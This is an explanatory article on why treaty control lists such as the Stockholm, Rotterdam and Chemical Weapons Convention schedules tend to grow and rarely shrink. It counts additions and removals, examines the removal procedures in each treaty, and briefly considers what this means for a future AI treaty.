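# Why treaty control lists grow and rarely shrink, and what that would mean for an AI treaty

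## What a treaty control list is and how it is changed

A control list is the annex, schedule or appendix that names the items an agreement's rules apply to. The body of the agreement sets out the duties, such as banning production or licensing exports. Many treaties have such a list. The United Nations drug conventions have schedules of narcotics and psychotropic substances, the Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of warfare agents and the chemicals used to make them, and CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has appendices of animals and plants.

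The member states of these treaties add entries far more often than they remove or relax them. The lists grow over decades, and some entries may remain after the danger that justified them has passed. Scholars of regulation call this kind of pattern a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. It matters for any future agreement on artificial intelligence, which would probably also need a list of models, chips or capabilities. Those items would change much faster than chemicals or species do.

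### Why the items sit in a list

Negotiators deliberately make the main text of a treaty slow to change. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), which covers toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far from where people release them, is typical. An amendment to its main text enters into force only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for the states that did. Ratification often requires a parliamentary vote. If every new chemical had to be added this way, the treaty would lag years behind the science, and each chemical would have a different set of participating states.

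The Stockholm Convention lists its chemicals in annexes, which have a faster amendment procedure than the main text. The convention's *Amendments* page describes both procedures. A government that does not respond to an amendment is not bound by a change to the main text, but it is bound by a change to the list after a year. Governments presumably accept this loss of control because the subject is narrow, since any additional annex may cover only procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. The criteria for listing a chemical are in separate annexes that the parties can change only by consensus, so the criteria are harder to change than the list.

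### From proposal to national law

Suppose researchers keep finding tarnolene, an imaginary flame retardant, in Arctic seals thousands of kilometres from any factory that uses it. Only a party to the Stockholm Convention can propose listing it. The proposal must include evidence on persistence, build-up in living tissue, long-range transport and harm. The convention's secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, whose members are experts designated by governments.

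The committee first screens tarnolene against the criteria. If it passes, the committee collects more data from governments and observers and writes a risk profile to assess whether the chemical's long-distance spread is likely to do enough harm to people or the environment to warrant global action. Lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop the proposal at this stage. If the committee finds that global action is warranted, it compares possible control measures in a risk management evaluation, then recommends whether the parties should consider listing the chemical. It tries to agree by consensus but can, as a last resort, adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If the committee rejects a proposal, a party can resubmit it. After a second rejection, the party can appeal to the conference of the parties, which may order the review to continue.

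The conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member states, decides whether to list tarnolene, in which annex and with what exemptions. The secretariat must send every party the proposed text at least six months beforehand. The parties first try for consensus, which means that no participating state formally objects. A delegation with doubts can therefore let the listing pass by keeping quiet. If every effort at consensus fails, three quarters of the parties present and voting, for example 120 of 160, can adopt the listing.

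A qualified majority is a threshold above one half, such as three quarters, and its effect depends on whether it is a share of all members or only of those voting. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, decides on the lists of the UN drug conventions. Under the 1971 and 1988 conventions, a change needs two thirds of the whole Commission, or 36 votes in favour, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Under the 1961 convention, a change needs only a simple majority of those voting yes or no, so abstentions are not counted.

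Once the conference has listed tarnolene, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary of the convention (the keeper of its official papers), notifies every party. A party that cannot accept the listing has one year from that notice to opt out by writing to the depositary, and it may withdraw the refusal later. In a real case, the notice for the *Amendments to Annexes A and C to the Stockholm Convention* (2017) covered three chemicals that the conference had listed that spring, including the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether, and gave any party unable to accept an amendment a year to report it.

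A government joining the Stockholm Convention may also declare that changes to the list will bind it only when it ratifies each one, which turns the opt-out into an opt-in. According to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022), listings that the conference had adopted in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2019 all entered into force for Canada on 1 August 2022, more than a decade after the first were adopted. If Canada had done nothing, each listing would have bound it about a year after notice, so it must have either opted out or made the declaration.

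The last step is national law. Each party must prohibit the production and use of an Annex A chemical, or take other legal and administrative measures to eliminate it, and must allow imports and exports only for safe disposal or permitted uses. Legislatures do not always act in time. In its proposal for the European Community to approve the convention, the European Commission (2003) wanted to be required to notify non-acceptance whenever Community law had not been updated within the year, so as to avoid a breach. Such an opt-out reflects a slow legislature and is little evidence of what anyone thinks of the chemical. Some users of tarnolene may also get more time. If the listing includes a specific exemption for, say, aircraft parts, a state can register for it. The registration normally lasts until five years after the listing enters into force, and the conference can extend it by up to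 five more.

All of this is listing, the addition of an item to a control list. Suppose that thirty years later new experiments show tarnolene breaking down much faster than the old tests suggested. The parties could take it off the list altogether, which is delisting. They could move it from Annex A, whose chemicals they must eliminate, to Annex B, whose chemicals they need only restrict. A move to a less strict part of the same list is downgrading. (The numbering of a list is not always a guide to its strictness. In the 1961 drug convention, Schedule IV holds the drugs under the tightest control and Schedule III the preparations under the lightest.)

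The parties could also leave tarnolene where it is and weaken the control by adding an exemption or changing a number in the entry. The real entry for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a family of industrial chemicals, covers chains of 10 to 13 carbon atoms with more than 48 per cent chlorine by weight. Their presence in a mixture can be excused as unintentional trace contamination only below 1 per cent. If the parties raised that limit to 5 per cent, some mixtures now under control could escape it, even though the list would be no shorter. Loosening means any change that weakens control of an item, whether by delisting, downgrading, a new exemption or a more permissive threshold.

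An entry is outdated when its controls no longer match the risk that justified them. They may be too strict because the risk has fallen, or too weak because it has grown.

### Lists that are not treaties

Some of the best-documented control lists belong to informal groups of exporting states. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Australia Group chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) describes how these groups work. Each member government can veto changes to the shared list. Members don't ratify the changes but make a political commitment to follow them, which gains legal force when each government copies the new text almost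 word for word into its own export rules.

The difference between a treaty's list and an export control list is clearest for chemical weapons, which both kinds cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules help its parties assure themselves of one another's compliance. They include the warfare agents themselves but omit some precursors that industry makes in such volume that effective monitoring looked unrealistic. The Australia Group's list guides decisions on export licences. It omits the agents but includes precursors that states are known or suspected to have sought for weapons, even very common ones. By the researcher Alexander Kelle's count, which Evans cites, 24 of the group's 63 precursors appeared on none of the convention's schedules. Governments outside the group have complained about these additional precursors.

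These groups are useful for studying how lists change because they revise theirs so often. Wassenaar's members may deal with 60 proposals in a year, while the other groups handle a few at a time or go long stretches without any. Evans also recorded that proposals to add an item come mostly from governments, often from defence ministries, while the idea of removing one often starts with a company whose product has fallen under the controls. Proposals to reword an existing entry are the most common. This evidence applies to treaties only with care, because a limited group of exporting states that spends six weeks a year on technical talks may manage revisions that a conference of nearly every government in the world could not. It may also deadlock where a treaty conference could vote.

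A member of an export-control group may add items to its national list, but the shared understanding is that it may not drop any that the group has agreed on. An early forerunner, the Declaration of London of 1909, had a similar rule. It sorted wartime goods into absolute contraband, conditional contraband and a free list, and it allowed a state to move goods to a stricter list on its own authority. According to Evans, states did so during the First World War until practically all trade was contraband.

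### The ratchet claim

The claim that control lists behave like a ratchet has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that additions outnumber removals, and the second is that entries stay on the list after their justification has weakened.

A control list can grow without any of its entries becoming outdated. Suppose a list opens with ten chemicals and gains twenty more over two decades, while the parties remove none. If all thirty are still as toxic and persistent as when they were listed, and manufacturers would go back to them if they could, then no entry is outdated and the list has grown only because toxicologists have learned more. A list that nobody has changed for forty years, on the other hand, may be full of outdated entries. The Stockholm Convention secretariat reports that the conference has amended the three annexes "to list additional POPs" (persistent organic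 pollutants), which is evidence of growth but not of outdated entries. One would expect chemicals that last for decades in soil and fat to stay listed. To find out whether a list is outdated, someone has to judge the present risk of each entry.

The idea comes from the study of domestic regulation. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan called it the "regulatory ratchet" in *Going by the Book* (1982), their book on unreasonable regulation in the United States. *Mozart and the Red Queen* (Ruhl and Salzman 2003), an article on how American administrative rules pile up, retells one of the book's cases. California's Food and Drug Division set out to prune its rules on canning low-acid foods, some of which dated from 1925. The division's experts and factions took a year to agree on a new set. Then the industry fought for changes, the lawyers redrafted everything and citizens' health groups joined in.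 Three years after the work began, an official reported that it had hardly advanced and the division now almost tried to avoid changing its standards.

Ruhl and Salzman use the term "one-way ratchet" and separate growth from persistence, much as the two-part claim does. They grant that a more complicated world may well need more rules, but that does not explain why the older ones remain.

Other writers also use the term to explain what causes the growth. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, a polemical article on American health care, argues that each regulation creates new problems, which people then address with more regulation. Something similar could happen under a chemicals treaty if manufacturers replaced each listed substance with a close relative that soon needed listing too. The two-part claim can be true whether or not this explanation is right.

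If disasters tighten rules and quiet years never relax them, the rules can only get stricter. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a blog post from The Incidental Economist, objects that in practice regulations often weaken, or effectively weaken, under pressure from special interests. The objection is a strong one for treaty lists, because many kinds of loosening leave the number of entries unchanged. Tarnolene, for example, could stay in Annex A and still be counted as listed, while exemptions let many of its old users carry on as before.

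## How many entries have been added and how many removed

The Stockholm Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 have records complete enough to count every change to their lists. Since these three chemical treaties took effect, their parties have brought 59 more chemicals or groups of chemicals under control and released none. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters to respect each country's decision on whether to accept the pesticides and industrial chemicals in its Annex III, but it does not ban any of them.

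| Treaty | Original entries | Additions | Deleted because a broader entry replaced them | Delistings | Downgradings | Entries at the count | Entry-years | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | 12 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 489 | May 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 43 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 1,228 | 2025 |
| Rotterdam Convention | 27 | 34 | 4 | 0 | none possible (one tier) | 57 | 970 | October 2025 |

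In each row, the number of entries now on the list equals the original entries plus additions, minus the entries that a broader one replaced. An entry-year is one year that one entry spends on the list.

The table doesn't cover the three UN drug conventions or CITES, and its zeros don't apply to them. Both systems have downgraded some entries. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs took cannabis out of the strictest drug schedule in 2020, and the CITES parties have moved populations of vicuña and Nile crocodile to a less strict appendix.

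### Two common claims

No chemical had been removed from the Stockholm Convention's annexes as of the May 2025 conference. The parties started with twelve pollutants, which the UN Environment Programme had singled out for assessment in 1995, according to the background page *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*. The convention's secretariat reports that the conference added nine chemicals in 2009 and between one and three at each of the eight meetings since.

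The legal texts are a better place to check for removals than a web page about new pollutants. The only change in them that resembles a removal dates from 2019 and appears in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024). The conference deleted the whole entry for PFOS, a stain repellent and firefighting chemical, but replaced it with a stricter one, so PFOS stayed on the list. The new entry allows one use with no end date, in bait for leaf-cutting ants, and two exemptions that expire, for some metal plating and some firefighting foam.

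The claim is true only in this narrow form, because the parties have loosened at least one entry without removing it. They listed UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, in 2023 and gave it another exemption two years later. In autumn 2025, the review committee could not agree on the only draft risk profile before it. The next conference will therefore have no new chemicals to consider for the first time since 2009, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The committee is still reviewing the PFOS exemptions and the concentration limit for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, so controls could become tighter or looser while the count stays at 37.

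The other claim, that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have never removed a chemical or moved one to a less strict schedule, also holds. Costanzi Research, which publishes annotated versions of chemical control lists, describes the parties' decisions of November 2019 as the first update of the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. Those decisions added four entries to Schedule 1, the strictest. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty, and its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists all twelve original entries under their old numbers and the new ones as 13 to 16. The decisions did not change Schedule 2, which has 14 entries, or Schedule 3, which has 17.

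There is less evidence for the years after 2019, but it supports the same conclusion. Singapore Customs (2025) still counted 16 chemicals or groups in Schedule 1. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports on the session that opened on 23 November 2026. The agenda it gives covers the budget, elections and a review of implementation, and does not mention the schedules.

The chemical weapons schedules are a poor example of a list that keeps growing, though. The parties have changed them once in 28 years, and they have grown by 9 per cent. Over a shorter period, the Stockholm list tripled and the Rotterdam list doubled. The schedules are evidence that entries stay once added, but they offer little evidence that governments add entries readily.

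A removal would also mean something different under each treaty. If the Stockholm parties delisted a pesticide, factories could make it again wherever national law allowed. If the Rotterdam parties delisted one, exporters would no longer have to follow the consent procedure. The chemical weapons schedules only determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Costanzi Research points out that using the newly listed nerve agents as weapons was already illegal before 2019, and it would remain illegal if the parties delisted them.

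### Deleted on paper

The Rotterdam parties have deleted four entries from the annex, but without taking any chemical off the list. Three of the deletions came at the first conference, in 2004. The decision, reprinted in the Australian Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annex III to the Rotterdam Convention* (2005), deleted certain formulations of the pesticides monocrotophos and parathion, along with crocidolite, or blue asbestos. The same decision listed monocrotophos and parathion in every form and crocidolite as one of five kinds of asbestos, so exporters of the three gained nothing from the deletions.

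The fourth deletion followed the same pattern. The Rotterdam Convention's *Information archive of the chemicals recommended for listing in Annex III* marks one strong liquid formulation of the insecticide methamidophos as "Removed from Annex III" in 2015. It was removed because methamidophos as a whole was added that year under the same decision, RC-7/4, as a separate table on the same page shows. The decision's first paragraph lists the chemical, and its second deletes the formulation.

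The date of a count can also matter. The broader entries for monocrotophos and parathion took effect in February 2005, but the narrow ones did not lapse until January 2006. A count of lines during those eleven months would have included both pesticides twice.

The 2004 decision also widened existing entries, which a count of entries doesn't show. The entry for methyl-parathion had covered liquid concentrates of 19.5, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The new wording covered everything from 19.5 per cent upwards, so a 45 per cent concentrate came under the treaty. The decision also extended three other entries to include more salts or esters of the pesticide each one listed. In 2017 the parties extended the entry for tributyltin compounds, which had covered only pesticides, to industrial uses as well.

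Counting asbestos as five entries, as the official total does, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention added 15 entries in 2004, 14 between 2008 and 2019, three in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 additions include the insecticide terbufos, whose listing is in the treaty text published by the UK government (2024). Adding these 34 entries to the original 27 and subtracting the four deletions gives 57, the same number as in the Rotterdam Convention's *Annex III Chemicals*. The tally could have missed a true removal only if it had also missed an addition.

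### Ratio and rate

The simplest measure of imbalance is the number of additions divided by the number of removals. Rotterdam has had 34 additions and 4 removals, or 8.5 additions per removal. This ratio understates the imbalance because four of the additions replaced the four removed entries. Without these replacements, the parties made 30 additions and no removals, so the ratio is undefined.

Ratios are also unstable when removals are rare. A single true removal would give Rotterdam a ratio of 30 to 1, and a second would halve it to 15 to 1, so a difference of that size between two treaties means little.

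A ratio also ignores time. Twenty additions and no removals are stronger evidence that entries rarely come off a list if the treaty is sixty years old than if it is three. The removal rate corrects for this by dividing removals by entry-years, the total number of years that all entries have spent on the list. In the table, original entries count from the year the treaty took effect, and later additions count from the year of the conference that adopted them.

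Rotterdam's annex had 39 entries after the first conference, and all of them were still there 21 years later, in their original or a broader form. Those entries account for 39 × 21 = 819 entry-years. The four chemicals added in 2013 contribute 12 years each, or 48, and the other later additions bring the total to 970. Counting the four entries that were deleted and replaced would give a rate of 4.1 removals per 1,000 entry-years, but without them the rate is zero, as it is for the other two treaties.

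The choice of starting date makes little difference here. Stockholm amendments take effect between one and two years after the conference adopts them. If each chemical were counted only from the date its amendment took effect, the Stockholm total of 489 entry-years would fall by about thirty.

Entries on a list with no removals so far could still have a small chance of being removed, and a longer record puts a lower ceiling on that chance. Suppose each entry had the same small chance *r* of removal every year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no removals in *N* entry-years would then be about *e*^(−*rN*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3, so 3/*N* is a rough ceiling on the removal rate. For Stockholm the ceiling is 3/489, or about 6 removals per 1,000 entry-years, compared with about 3 per 1,000 for Rotterdam and 2.4 per 1,000 for the chemical weapons schedules.

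Even at the Stockholm ceiling of 6 removals per 1,000 entry-years, an average entry would stay on the list for around 160 years. This assumes that the chance of removal stays constant, which there are good reasons to doubt.

### The age of a list

Counting entry-years gives an entry's first year on a list the same weight as its fortieth. For example, two lists could have parties equally willing to remove outdated entries, and entries that typically become outdated after 30 years. If one list has 100 entries that are all 10 years old and the other has 20 that are all 50 years old, both have accumulated 1,000 entry-years. The second list would have had many removals and the first none, even though the first list's rules and politics are no more rigid.

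Entries have been listed for an average of about 13 years on the Stockholm list, 17 on the Rotterdam list and 26 on the chemical weapons schedules. The absence of removals from the Stockholm list is therefore the weakest evidence of the three. Fourteen of its 25 additions date from 2015 or later, and ten years is hardly long enough for the case against such a persistent chemical to collapse.

The early years of a treaty also distort the number of additions. The nine chemicals added to the Stockholm Convention in 2009 were the conference's first additions. They were a backlog that had built up over years, and governments already knew about many of them during that time. One of them, the pesticide chlordecone, went on sale in 1958. At the 2009 rate, the next eight meetings would have added 72 more chemicals, but they added 16. A fair comparison would use the first twenty years of each treaty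 and would also look at how old entries were when they were removed. No row shows any removals, so those ages can't be compared yet.

### How much one entry covers

An entry can cover a single chemical or a large family of them. In Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, entry 11 is one chemical, chlorosarin. Entry 9 covers four, because one part of the molecule can be any of four small carbon groups. Entry 1, the sarin family, allows the same four groups in one position and any of hundreds of larger ones in another. Every combination counts as listed, so the entry covers well over a thousand chemicals, most of which nobody has a reason to make.

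Some groups have no fixed membership. The Stockholm entry for PFHxS, a relative of PFOS, includes any substance that contains a particular fluorinated fragment and could break down into PFHxS. The secretariat keeps an "indicative list" of qualifying substances, and the review committee continues to work on such lists. When chemists find another qualifying substance, it is already controlled, without a vote or a change in the number of entries.

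The size of the unit affects removals even more than additions. Suppose one treaty names 50 solvents individually and later removes five. It has ten additions for every removal. Another treaty lists the same 50 solvents as one family and later writes an exemption for the same five into the entry. It has one addition and no removals, so its list appears never to shrink, even though both treaties now control the same 45 solvents. Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention has an exemption of this kind for the insecticide fonofos, which would otherwise fall within a large family of phosphorus compounds. The negotiators included that exemption from the start. If the parties had instead added it in 2010, they would have loosened the controls, but the table would look the same.

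Counting chemicals instead of entries still requires someone to decide what counts as one item. *Export Control Handbook for Chemicals* (Arnes Novau, Francescangeli and Sevini, 2025) compiles every chemical whose export the European Union controls, whether under the Chemical Weapons Convention or under the Union's own rules. It covers around 2,100 chemicals, 3,700 entries and 408 customs codes. There are more entries than chemicals because many chemicals appear under several regulations. To end all controls on one of these chemicals, a government might have to delete it from several lists, which a careless count would record as several removals.

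Official sources are also sometimes inconsistent about where a chemical is listed. The Stockholm secretariat's summary table puts PFHxS in both Annex A and Annex C, which covers unintentional releases, but the decision added it only to Annex A. Using the table doesn't change the number of chemicals counted, but it adds one to the number of annex listings. If the secretariat later corrected the table, the correction would look like a removal.

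### Old entries and outdated entries

It can be hard to tell an outdated entry from one that is merely old, as the Stockholm additions of 2009 show. The parties listed chlordecone, although the secretariat says nobody reports making or using it any more. They also listed hexabromobiphenyl, a flame retardant that manufacturers used mainly in the 1970s, and pentachlorobenzene, which the main producing countries stopped making decades ago.

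Trade in these chemicals had already ended when they were listed, but the parties evidently did not consider the entries outdated. A ban on an abandoned chemical keeps it from coming back and obliges governments to deal with old stockpiles and waste. The secretariat describes a ban on hexabromobiphenyl as feasible and inexpensive, since alternatives exist for every use. The low cost probably made these chemicals easy to add, and it also makes manufacturers unlikely to campaign for their removal.

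A chemical can also fall out of use but still be produced as waste. Farmers stopped using alpha- and beta-hexachlorocyclohexane as insecticides years ago, but factories that make the related insecticide lindane produce 6 to 10 tonnes of the other forms for every tonne of lindane, and large stockpiles remain. An audit that covered only sales would miss this waste.

### What a count of drugs or wildlife would need

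The drug conventions need different counting rules, because a longer schedule does not always mean more control. UNODC explains that every drug in Schedule IV of the 1961 convention must also be in Schedule I, so adding up the lengths of the schedules counts the most strictly controlled drugs twice. When the Commission removes a drug from Schedule IV alone, the drug is downgraded but remains listed in Schedule I.

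Schedule III lists medical preparations that are unlikely to be abused and exempts them from some of the controls that apply to the drugs they contain. If the Commission adds a cough medicine containing codeine to Schedule III, control of that medicine gets weaker, but a simple count of entries would show only an addition.

Additions and removals are hard to count for CITES because it is unclear what counts as one item. A single entry covers the entire orchid family, with tens of thousands of species, while the African elephant appears in two appendices because some national populations have a less strict status than the rest. Moving one country's elephants to the less strict appendix loosens controls only for that country. If taxonomists split a listed species into two, the number of listed species rises even though no government has decided anything. A usable tally would have to record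 which species and populations each decision affected, and separate changes of name from changes of control.

### Proposals that fail

A count of additions and removals leaves out proposals that failed, which is a serious gap when testing whether lists are harder to shrink than to grow. If a treaty's parties have removed nothing in twenty years, they may have rejected fifty requests for removal or received none, and those two cases need different explanations.

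Proposed additions fail far more often than a growing list suggests. The news agency Pressenza named ten candidates that had passed review by the treaty's expert committee before the Rotterdam Convention's 2025 conference. The conference accepted two, the insecticide carbosulfan and one formulation of another insecticide, fenthion. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* reports that it could not agree on several others, including mercury, methyl bromide and chlorpyrifos.

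Governments at the Stockholm conference agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos during the same fortnight that the other conference failed to agree on a consent procedure for exporting it. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) records the Stockholm listing. The two treaties have many members in common, so many of the same states took part in both decisions. A treaty's success rate therefore depends heavily on its own procedures and politics, and not only on how dangerous the chemical is.

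Success rates also depend on whether one counts chemicals or attempts. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos* reports that fenthion was listed after a decade of blocking, and quotes a Kenyan campaigner who put the delay over paraquat, a weedkiller, at twelve years. Suppose a pesticide fails at five conferences and passes at the sixth. Its success rate is 100 per cent by chemical and 17 per cent by attempt. The Rotterdam archive shows only chemicals that the parties went on to list or remove, so someone relying on it alone would conclude that proposals never fail.

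The few proposals made under the Chemical Weapons Convention did better. The two proposals from 2019 had five distinct parts, not counting overlap. Four passed, and Russia dropped the fifth after the OPCW's staff judged the chemicals in it unsuitable for Schedule 1. This 80 per cent success rate comes from a single round of bargaining, in which the governments settled their differences before the conference decided.

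None of the records behind the table mentions a proposal for true removal, whether it passed or failed, which limits what we can conclude from the zeros. Suppose the Rotterdam parties had received two removal proposals since 2004 and accepted them at the same rate as additions in 2025, one in five. The chance that both would fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the most likely result would be no removals, even without any bias against removal. The chance that every proposal would fail drops to about 11 per cent with ten proposals and about 1 per cent with twenty. Only with about twenty proposals would the zero begin to suggest resistance to removal in particular.

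CITES is the natural place for such a test, because its conferences consider proposals in both directions and publish the outcomes. The test would compare how often proposals to list or upgrade a species pass with how often proposals to delist or downgrade one pass, counting withdrawn and amended proposals separately. A lower pass rate for delisting and downgrading would be better evidence of a ratchet than a count of removals. Equal rates would not rule out a ratchet, because governments tend not to propose changes they expect to be rejected. If they proposed only the removals most likely to pass, the pass rate would be high but would not reflect the removals that nobody proposed.

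## What treaty texts say about removal

One possible reason governments have removed so few entries is that the treaties give them no way to do it. Some treaties contain no rule on removal, but others apply the same rules to additions and removals, and a few make removal harder than listing.

| Agreement | Provisions on changing the list | Position of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Articles 8 and 22(4) | Silent: a detailed path for listing, only a general power to amend for anything else |
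| Chemical Weapons Convention | Article XV(4) and (5) | Equal procedure, but the written criteria cover listing only |
| 1961, 1971 and 1988 drug conventions | Articles 3, 2 and 12 respectively | Equal |
| Rotterdam Convention | Articles 5 to 9 and 22(5) | Nearly equal: removal requires new information |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Article XV and Resolution Conf. 9.24 | Equal in the treaty, stricter in the resolution |
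| Declaration of London | Articles 23, 25 and 26 | Stricter: any state could add items, but could waive them only for itself |

### Silence in the Stockholm Convention

Article 8 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* is titled "Listing of Chemicals in Annexes A, B and C", and all nine of its paragraphs are about listing. Annexes D, E and F set out the screening criteria and the information needed for each later stage of the review. The convention has no matching article or annex for removing a chemical.

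The parties to the Stockholm Convention can almost certainly delist chemicals. Article 22(4) governs "amendments to Annex A, B or C", and deleting a line from an annex is an amendment in the ordinary sense. The negotiators did not limit the article to additions, and no such limit appears in the secretariat's summary of it. The parties have also changed the annexes in ways that were not listings, such as by replacing the PFOS entry in 2019 and giving UV-328 another exemption in 2025. Their power to amend must therefore extend beyond the listing procedure in Article 8.

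The Stockholm Convention is often said to have no delisting procedure, but this is correct only in the sense that it has no dedicated one. A lawyer could argue otherwise by comparing it with the Rotterdam Convention, whose negotiators wrote an article on removal in 1998. Three years later, the Stockholm negotiators dealt with a closely related subject and left such an article out, perhaps because they meant listings to be permanent. But then even a unanimous conference could not delete an entry that everyone considered a mistake without first amending the main text, and negotiators who wanted such a drastic rule would probably have written it down.

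A government that wanted to delist tarnolene, the imaginary flame retardant, would propose an amendment, and the conference would decide after the same notice and under the same voting rules as for a listing. Article 22 does not require a screening, a risk profile or a comparison of control measures for a removal. Under the treaty text, a chemical can therefore leave the list in fewer steps than it took to get on.

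The lack of set steps for removal would probably hurt the proposal to take tarnolene off the list. Annex D treats a half-life of more than two months in water as one sign of persistence. If new tests put tarnolene's half-life at six weeks, its defenders would say it no longer belonged on the list. Other delegations could reply that the chemical still turns up in Arctic seals, and the parties have never agreed whether failing the screening criteria is a ground for removal. The conference could ask its review committee for advice, because Article 19(6) lets it set the committee's terms of reference, but it would first have to design the review.

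A deletion would also take effect unevenly. The one-year opt-out applies to every amendment of the three annexes, so a government that objected to the deletion could keep the old entry in force for itself. A state that chose under Article 25(4) to ratify each amendment separately would still have to ban tarnolene under the treaty until it ratified the deletion.

The exemption rules, by contrast, can tighten controls without a decision by the conference. Under Article 4(9), once no party is registered for a particular type of exemption, no party may register for it again. A permitted use can therefore end permanently when the last registered country lets its five-year registration lapse. The convention has no equivalent rule that automatically removes a chemical from the list when it stops meeting the criteria.

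### One procedure for both directions

Article XV(4) of the current *Chemical Weapons Convention* puts "all changes to the Annex on Chemicals" through a single procedure. Any party can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receipt to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference. Approved changes normally enter into force 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

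A deletion that nobody opposed could pass in about six months without a vote and take effect six months later. The parties have already used this procedure to loosen a control. Governments had to give 30 days' notice before transferring saxitoxin, a shellfish poison listed in Schedule 1, even in the tiny amounts used in diagnostic kits. A change that took effect on 31 October 1999 let them send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes without the waiting period. The change amended the verification annex and left saxitoxin in Schedule 1, so it would not show up in a count of the chemicals on the schedules.

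The written criteria favor additions more than the procedure does. The guidelines for each schedule concern whether a chemical should be "included", and they contain no separate test for removing one. Governments could use the same criteria to justify a removal, but some criteria, once met, are met permanently. One criterion for Schedules 1 and 3 is that someone has produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. Phosgene will always meet it because armies used it in the First World War. Other criteria can stop being met. For instance, a Schedule 1 chemical should have little or no peaceful use, but medical researchers might find a use for it.

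The guidelines also make it awkward to move a chemical to a less restrictive schedule. Large commercial production counts against placing a chemical in Schedule 2 and is one of the criteria for Schedule 3. Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used to make mustard gas, might therefore belong in Schedule 3 if demand for it grew enormously. But the guidelines for Schedule 3 cover only chemicals "not listed in other Schedules", so on a strict reading the parties would first have to remove thiodiglycol from Schedule 2. A single proposal could presumably make both changes.

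The drug conventions treat additions and removals more evenly. According to UNODC, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs may add substances, transfer them between schedules or remove them under Article 3 of the 1961 convention, Articles 2 and 3 of the 1971 convention and Article 12 of the 1988 convention. Within each treaty, all of these changes require the same majority. A party to the treaty can start the process for adding or removing a substance. So can the World Health Organization (WHO) under the 1961 and 1971 conventions and the International Narcotics Control Board, an expert body that monitors the treaties, under the 1988 one. Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the result, and the council may confirm, alter or reverse it.

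The conventions differ in how much freedom they give the Commission. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation, so it cannot remove a drug that WHO's experts want to keep on the list. Under the 1971 convention, it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it may weigh economic, social and legal factors and remove a substance against WHO's advice. In principle, the 1971 rules leave governments freer to remove an entry than the rules of any other treaty in the table.

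The UN drug conventions allow controls to be tightened provisionally but not loosened. While WHO is still assessing a new drug, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs may decide under the 1961 convention that the parties should provisionally apply all Schedule I controls. Under the 1971 convention, the parties must at least consider provisional controls if a substance looks suitable for one of the two strictest schedules. Neither treaty provides for provisional release, so a listed substance that seems harmless must wait for the full assessment and the vote. The obvious reason for the difference is that traffickers can exploit a delay in listing, but delay also harms patients who need a medicine under excessive controls.

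Old entries can also affect new ones, because the criteria partly refer back to the list. WHO recommends a drug for Schedule I or II of the 1961 convention if it resembles the drugs already there in its liability to abuse and its ill effects. Under the guidelines for chemical weapons, a close structural relationship to a Schedule 1 chemical, together with comparable properties, is likewise a reason to add a chemical to that schedule. Governments may therefore go on judging new candidates against an outdated entry that remains on the list. Removing that entry could also call into question later ones justified by comparison with it.

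### The Rotterdam removal article

Article 9 of the Rotterdam Convention, "Removal of Chemicals from Annex III", is the clearest removal provision in any of these treaties. For example, the parties might list a pesticide after two countries banned it because one study linked it to liver damage. If a much larger study later finds no such effect, any party can send that study to the secretariat, which passes it to the Chemical Review Committee. If the committee decides that the listing no longer meets the criteria, it recommends removal and revises the decision guidance document, the background paper that importing governments use to decide whether to accept the chemical. The conference of the parties then decides whether to remove the chemical from the annex.

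The steps for removal closely follow those for listing, but removal is easier to start. It needs information from only one party, while a listing based on national bans needs notifications from at least two of the convention's geographic regions.

Article 9 allows removal only on the basis of information that was unavailable when the conference listed the chemical. A government that thinks the committee misread the original study has nothing new to submit, so it can't use Article 9. It has no other way to reopen the listing, because Article 22(5) requires every amendment of Annex III to go through Articles 5 to 9. Article 22(5) also requires consensus both to add a chemical and to remove one.

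### Two standards of evidence in CITES

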